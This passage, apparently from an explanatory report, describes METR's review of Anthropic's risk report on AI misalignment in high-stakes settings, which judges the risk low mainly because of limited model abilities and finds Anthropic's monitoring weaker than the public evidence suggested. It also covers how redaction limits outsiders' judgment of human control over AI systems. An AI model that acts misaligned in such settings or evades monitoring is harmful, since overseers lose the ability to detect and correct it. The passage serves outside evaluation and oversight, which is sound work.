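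METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also guess that the risk is low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

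Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

The reason for a low risk rating matters more than the rating. An army could correctly call a munition safe because it flies only a short distance, but it would need a different argument for a version with ten times the range. AI developers will likewise need better evidence of alignment, or stronger limits and monitoring, as their models become more capable.

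Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether people have meaningful control over an AI system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.
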